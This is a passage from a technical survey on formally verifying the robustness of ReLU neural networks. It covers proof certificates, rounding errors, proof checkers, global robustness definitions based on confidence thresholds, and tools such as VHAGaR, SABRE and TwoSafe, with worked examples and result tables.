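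Certificates can also shorten the search. The first case assumes only that h1 is inactive, so its certificate proves that h1 must be active in any counterexample. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) turns such results into clauses like those that NeuralSAT learns from failed cases.

Replacing a strict inequality with a non-strict one can leave a gap in a proof. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* works through a similar network with margin 1/2 − h1 − h2, where a counterexample needs a negative margin. To avoid the strict inequality, it tests for a margin of −1/12 or less, so the resulting certificate does not by itself rule out margins between −1/12 and 0. The example network does not have this problem because a margin of exactly 0 already gives label B.

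A certificate applies to exact arithmetic, but it can prove a margin large enough to tolerate rounding errors in the network. The sums in the table are all −0.1, so the margin is at least 0.1 throughout the region. Rounding cannot change the label if it moves the margin by less than 0.1. A separate analysis, such as Murray's, has to prove that rounding stays within this limit.

### Proof checkers and their coverage

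Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise linear activation functions. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, so rounding can affect the check too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) reports on the first checker that has been formally proved correct. The checker is written in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover. Most other verifiers do not produce proofs that it could check.

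The proofs can be long, because each case needs its own certificate. Reluplex averaged about 37,000 splits per network when it proved property 1 for 41 collision-avoidance networks. A proof that followed the same search would need tens of thousands of certificates per network.

Proving part of a verifier correct is easier than proving all of it. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) uses the verification language Dafny to prove the correctness of the component that divides up the problem in the verifier VeRAPAk. The proof does not cover the rest of the program.

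### Remedies for each formulation

Farkas certificates suit Reluplex and its successors best, because the simplex method already finds the multipliers when it shows that a case has no solution. The cases in a mixed-integer search are also linear programs, so they have such certificates too. But a commercial optimizer also simplifies the problem and adds cutting planes in ways the user cannot inspect, and a full proof would have to justify these steps. Jia and Rinard consider outward rounding in the optimizer more practical than exact arithmetic. The mixed-integer verifier FMIPVerify accounts for rounding in the network, but its developers tested it only on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

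Exhaustive search needs none of these remedies because it runs the network itself on every possible input. The result holds on other machines only if they compute the same values.

In the grid method behind the two-player game, the network is also evaluated as it runs, but only at the grid points. The Lipschitz constant that extends the result to the inputs between them applies to exact arithmetic. On the three-digit computer, with x1 = 0.799, the computed margin falls from 0.006 at x2 = 0.495 to −0.002 at x2 = 0.497, a rate of 4, although the Lipschitz constant is 2. The margin required at each grid point must therefore include an allowance for rounding, like D in Murray's method.

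The constant must also be a true upper limit. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above, and tracks the rounding errors. This took 5 to 91 seconds for each image network.

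## Guarantees for all inputs instead of one

Even a proof that allows for rounding errors covers only one input and the region around it. Users also need to know whether the network is robust on inputs it has not yet received. Researchers have tried proving local robustness for many test inputs, and proving a property of all pairs of nearby inputs.

### What local proofs leave uncovered

In the example network, a region of radius 0.1 is a square with sides of 0.2, or 4% of the input space. With 784 pixels between 0 and 1, a region of the same radius covers at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space, about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. Proofs for all 10,000 images in the MNIST test set would together cover at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of it.

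Nearly all of the remaining space is noise that no scanner would produce. But a verifier can't simply exclude the noise, because the meaningful inputs generally have no formal description, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*. They add that robustness in some regions does not imply robustness in others.

The usual summary is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust at a fixed radius. For the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues checked in full, this share is 95.62% at radius 0.1. The share among new images from the same source as the test images should be within about 0.4 percentage points of this figure, with 95% confidence. This statistical estimate does not prove that any particular new image is robust, and it does not apply to images from another source or images chosen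 by an attacker.

The share also doesn't show differences between inputs. An image with a maximum safe radius of 0.11 counts the same as one with a radius of 0.4, and all the failures could be images of the same digit. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which verifies inputs in groups, argues for complete verification because it allows a faithful comparison of two networks. But timeouts can prevent such a comparison, as they did for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kaulen checked.

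### Why the simplest global definition fails

On a continuous input space, only a network that gives every input the same label can be locally robust at every input, meaning that any two inputs within distance δ of each other have the same label. On a line from an input with label A to one with label B, the label must change somewhere, and inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together.

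In the example network, (0.79, 0.5) has label A with a margin of 0.02, while (0.8, 0.5) has label B. For 27% of all inputs, there is an input with the other label within radius 0.1. Any classifier with two labels has a boundary between them, so this is not a fault of the network.

### Two copies of the network

Katz and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the change in the scores instead of the label. They encode two copies of the network whose inputs can differ by at most δ. The network is ε-globally robust if no score can differ by more than ε between the copies. A network with several labels can meet this definition, but the definition alone does not determine where the label can change. An input keeps its label if its margin is above 2ε, because one score can fall by ε while another rises by ε.

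The second copy doubles the number of ReLUs. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs, the worst case rises from 2³⁰⁰ combinations to 2⁶⁰⁰. The inputs also range over the whole input space instead of a small region, so fewer ReLUs can be proved stable from their bounds. In the example network, all four ReLUs in the two copies are unstable. Katz and colleagues could therefore prove global robustness only for small networks.

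### A confidence threshold

Another fix is to require robustness only for inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. The global claim then holds for the example network. The margin changes by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance, so it changes by at most 0.2 within distance 0.1. Inputs with a margin above 0.2 therefore keep label A, and those with a margin below −0.2 keep label B.

The threshold cannot be lower, because (0.7, 0.5) has a margin of exactly 0.2 and (0.8, 0.5) has label B. The guarantee covers 72% of the input space, and 73% is robust at this radius, so the threshold excludes very few robust inputs here.

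A program can also apply such a test to each input as it arrives, as the certifier Murray tested does. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote such a program in Dafny and proved it correct in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They also showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier, unverified certifiers.

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) measures confidence as the highest probability that softmax assigns to any label. If the confidence at an input is above a threshold κ, every input within the permitted distance must get the same label. With two labels, a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.55.

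They check this definition with two copies of the network in Marabou. Marabou does not support softmax, so they approximate it with maxima and a sigmoid made of 35 straight segments. The error is at most 0.01 with two labels but can reach 0.34 with five. With five labels, guaranteeing robustness above a confidence of 0.9 would therefore require proving it for the approximate network above a confidence of about 0.56.

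The experiments used four networks with up to 50 neurons. For one that assesses credit risk, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. It proved the other three robust at thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less. With two labels, however, a threshold just above 0.5 excludes only inputs very close to the decision boundary, and a network that always gave the same label would also pass. So would a network whose confidence never reached the threshold. A global proof is therefore informative only together with the network's accuracy and the share of real inputs on which its confidence exceeds the threshold.

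The same method can test fairness by comparing people who differ in a sensitive attribute. For a network that predicts reoffending, changing a person's ethnicity could alter the label even at a confidence above 0.99. Marabou took almost three hours to prove that this could not happen above 0.999.

### Finding the lowest threshold

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the lowest threshold for which the global claim holds. They use the margin as the measure of confidence and write two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, using MIPVerify's encoding. The program maximizes the margin that a permitted change can overcome. For the example network at distance 0.1, this maximum is 0.2, from the pair (0.7, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5).

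Their tool, VHAGaR, can stop at any time with a lower and an upper bound on the threshold. Any pair of inputs with different labels gives a lower bound, and the optimizer's relaxation gives an upper bound, above which the network is proved robust. VHAGaR speeds up the search in two ways:

- It looks for neurons whose values in the two copies are related. If the change blackens one corner of the image, a neuron that receives no pixels from that corner has the same value in both copies, so one binary variable is enough.
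- It runs an attack that starts from up to 10,000 inputs and searches for inputs that have a large margin but can still be misclassified. This gives the optimizer a good lower bound from the start.

Together, these made VHAGaR about 79 times faster than the mixed-integer program alone. The largest network had 2,077 neurons. The results below are for an MNIST network with 550 neurons, averaged over pairs of original and wrong labels. The thresholds are percentages of the largest margin any input can have. The third column gives the threshold that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would have found necessary from local checks of 70,000 images in the dataset.

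| Permitted change | Threshold, VHAGaR | Threshold, dataset images only | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 18% | 166 |
| Brightness raised by up to 0.25 | 29–31% | 6% | 94 |
| Black 9 × 9 square starting at the centre | 36% | 9% | 1.2 |
| Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0% | 0.8 |
| Shift of 1 to 3 pixels each way | 93% | 19% | 3.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 80–81% | 11% | 1.6 |

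The local checks greatly underestimate the threshold because VHAGaR also covers inputs unlike any in the dataset, including noise. For the same reason, some of the guarantees are nearly useless in practice. The largest margin of any image in the dataset averages only 30% of the maximum, so for a typical pair of labels, the guarantees against shifts and rotation apply to none of the images.

An adversarially trained network with 100 neurons did better. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, its threshold was 57–58%, while the dataset's largest margin was 73% of the maximum.

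### Verifying differences directly in 2026

Bounding the two copies separately ignores how close their inputs are. In the example network, interval arithmetic over the whole input space puts each margin between −1.4 and 0.6, which would allow the margins to differ by as much as 2. At distance 0.1, they can differ by at most 0.2.

Newer verifiers also bound the differences between corresponding neurons. Write Δ for the change from the first input to the second. The changes in x1 and x2 are between −0.1 and 0.1, so Δz1 and Δz2, the changes in the weighted sums, are between −0.2 and 0.2. A ReLU never increases a difference, so Δh1 and Δh2 are at most 0.2 each, and the margin can fall by at most 0.4. Linear limits are tighter:

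Δh1 ≤ (Δz1 + 0.2)/2

Δh2 ≤ (Δz2 + 0.2)/2

Since Δz1 + Δz2 = 2Δx1, these add up to Δx1 + 0.2, which is at most 0.3. Splitting on whether Δz1 and Δz2 are positive or negative gives the exact limit of 0.2. For instance, if both are positive, Δh1 + Δh2 is at most 2Δx1.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split on the signs of such differences instead of on individual ReLUs. Their tool, SABRE, checks whether a chosen output can change by more than a set amount, a property similar to the one Katz and colleagues defined. RaVeN, a verifier that does not split, solved 115 of 817 problems, and SABRE solved another 204. The best version that split on individual neurons solved only 98 beyond RaVeN's 115, although it did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10.

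SABRE is incomplete, because knowing the sign of Δz does not determine Δh exactly. Its image results are also far from global, because both inputs had to lie in a small box around one image. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this box allowed changes of at most 12/256 per pixel.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) returns to confidence thresholds but weakens the requirement. Its symmetric definition counts a change of label as a violation only if the network is confident about both inputs. This suits systems that refer low-confidence cases to a person. In the example network, the definition lowers the necessary margin from 0.2 to 0.1, because a margin above 0.1 and one below −0.1 differ by more than 0.2. The guarantee then covers 86% of the input space.

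Their tool, TwoSafe, represents each pair of nearby inputs by a shared part and two small independent parts. For a coordinate between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, these are

x = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t

x′ = 0.5 + 0.45s + 0.05t′

where s, t and t′ range from −1 to 1. This covers every permitted pair and no others. When TwoSafe needs tighter bounds, it splits the range of s, t or t′. Cutting the input space in two would miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

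TwoSafe also replaces the softmax approximation with a simpler condition. A confidence above τ requires a margin of at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9.

The table gives the lowest of the tested confidence thresholds that TwoSafe proved within two hours. The one-sided definition is the original 2024 definition.

| Network | ReLUs | Distance | One-sided | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
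| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The activity-recognition network has 561 sensor inputs, and the proofs cover its entire normalised input space. The collision-avoidance proofs cover only a box in which the distance to the intruder and both speeds vary little. The permitted changes are also tiny. The activity inputs range from −1 to 1, so a distance of 0.001 is 0.05% of that range.

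*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies a similar confidence-based definition to networks whose inputs are binary vectors. Two inputs count as close if each numerical feature differs by at most a fixed whole number and all categorical features are identical.

### Choosing the region

Both local and global guarantees depend on which changes the user permits. A limit on distance is often a poor substitute for "looks the same to a person". A person would barely notice if a sharp-edged image shifted by one pixel, but the shift can turn black pixels white, which is an L∞ distance of 1. At a radius of only 0.5, the region around every image already contains the same uniform grey image, so no classifier can be robust at that radius for two images with different labels.

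Neither the manipulations in DLV nor the features in Wu and colleagues' game solve this problem, because both only restrict which pixels or neurons change and by how much. VHAGaR instead encodes some visible changes directly:

- Brightening adds the same unknown amount to every pixel, which is a linear constraint.
- Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by an unknown factor. In a global query the pixels are unknown too, so the constraint is quadratic.
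- Rotation makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones. The weights depend on sines and cosines of the angle, so VHAGaR handles only one fixed angle at a time.

Blurring at a fixed strength is also a weighted average and could be encoded in the same way. VHAGaR does not include it, but the finite tests in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* do.

These encodings match what people see better than a distance does, but each proof covers only the exact change it encodes. A proof for a 10° rotation does not cover a 9° rotation, and separate proofs for rotation and brightness do not cover an image that is both rotated and brighter.

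A correct proof can still be misleading if the region is badly chosen. A region that is too narrow can be free of adversarial examples even though harmless-looking changes just outside it alter the label. If a region is wide enough to include both a 3 and an 8, a "robust" verdict proves that the network misclassifies at least one of them.
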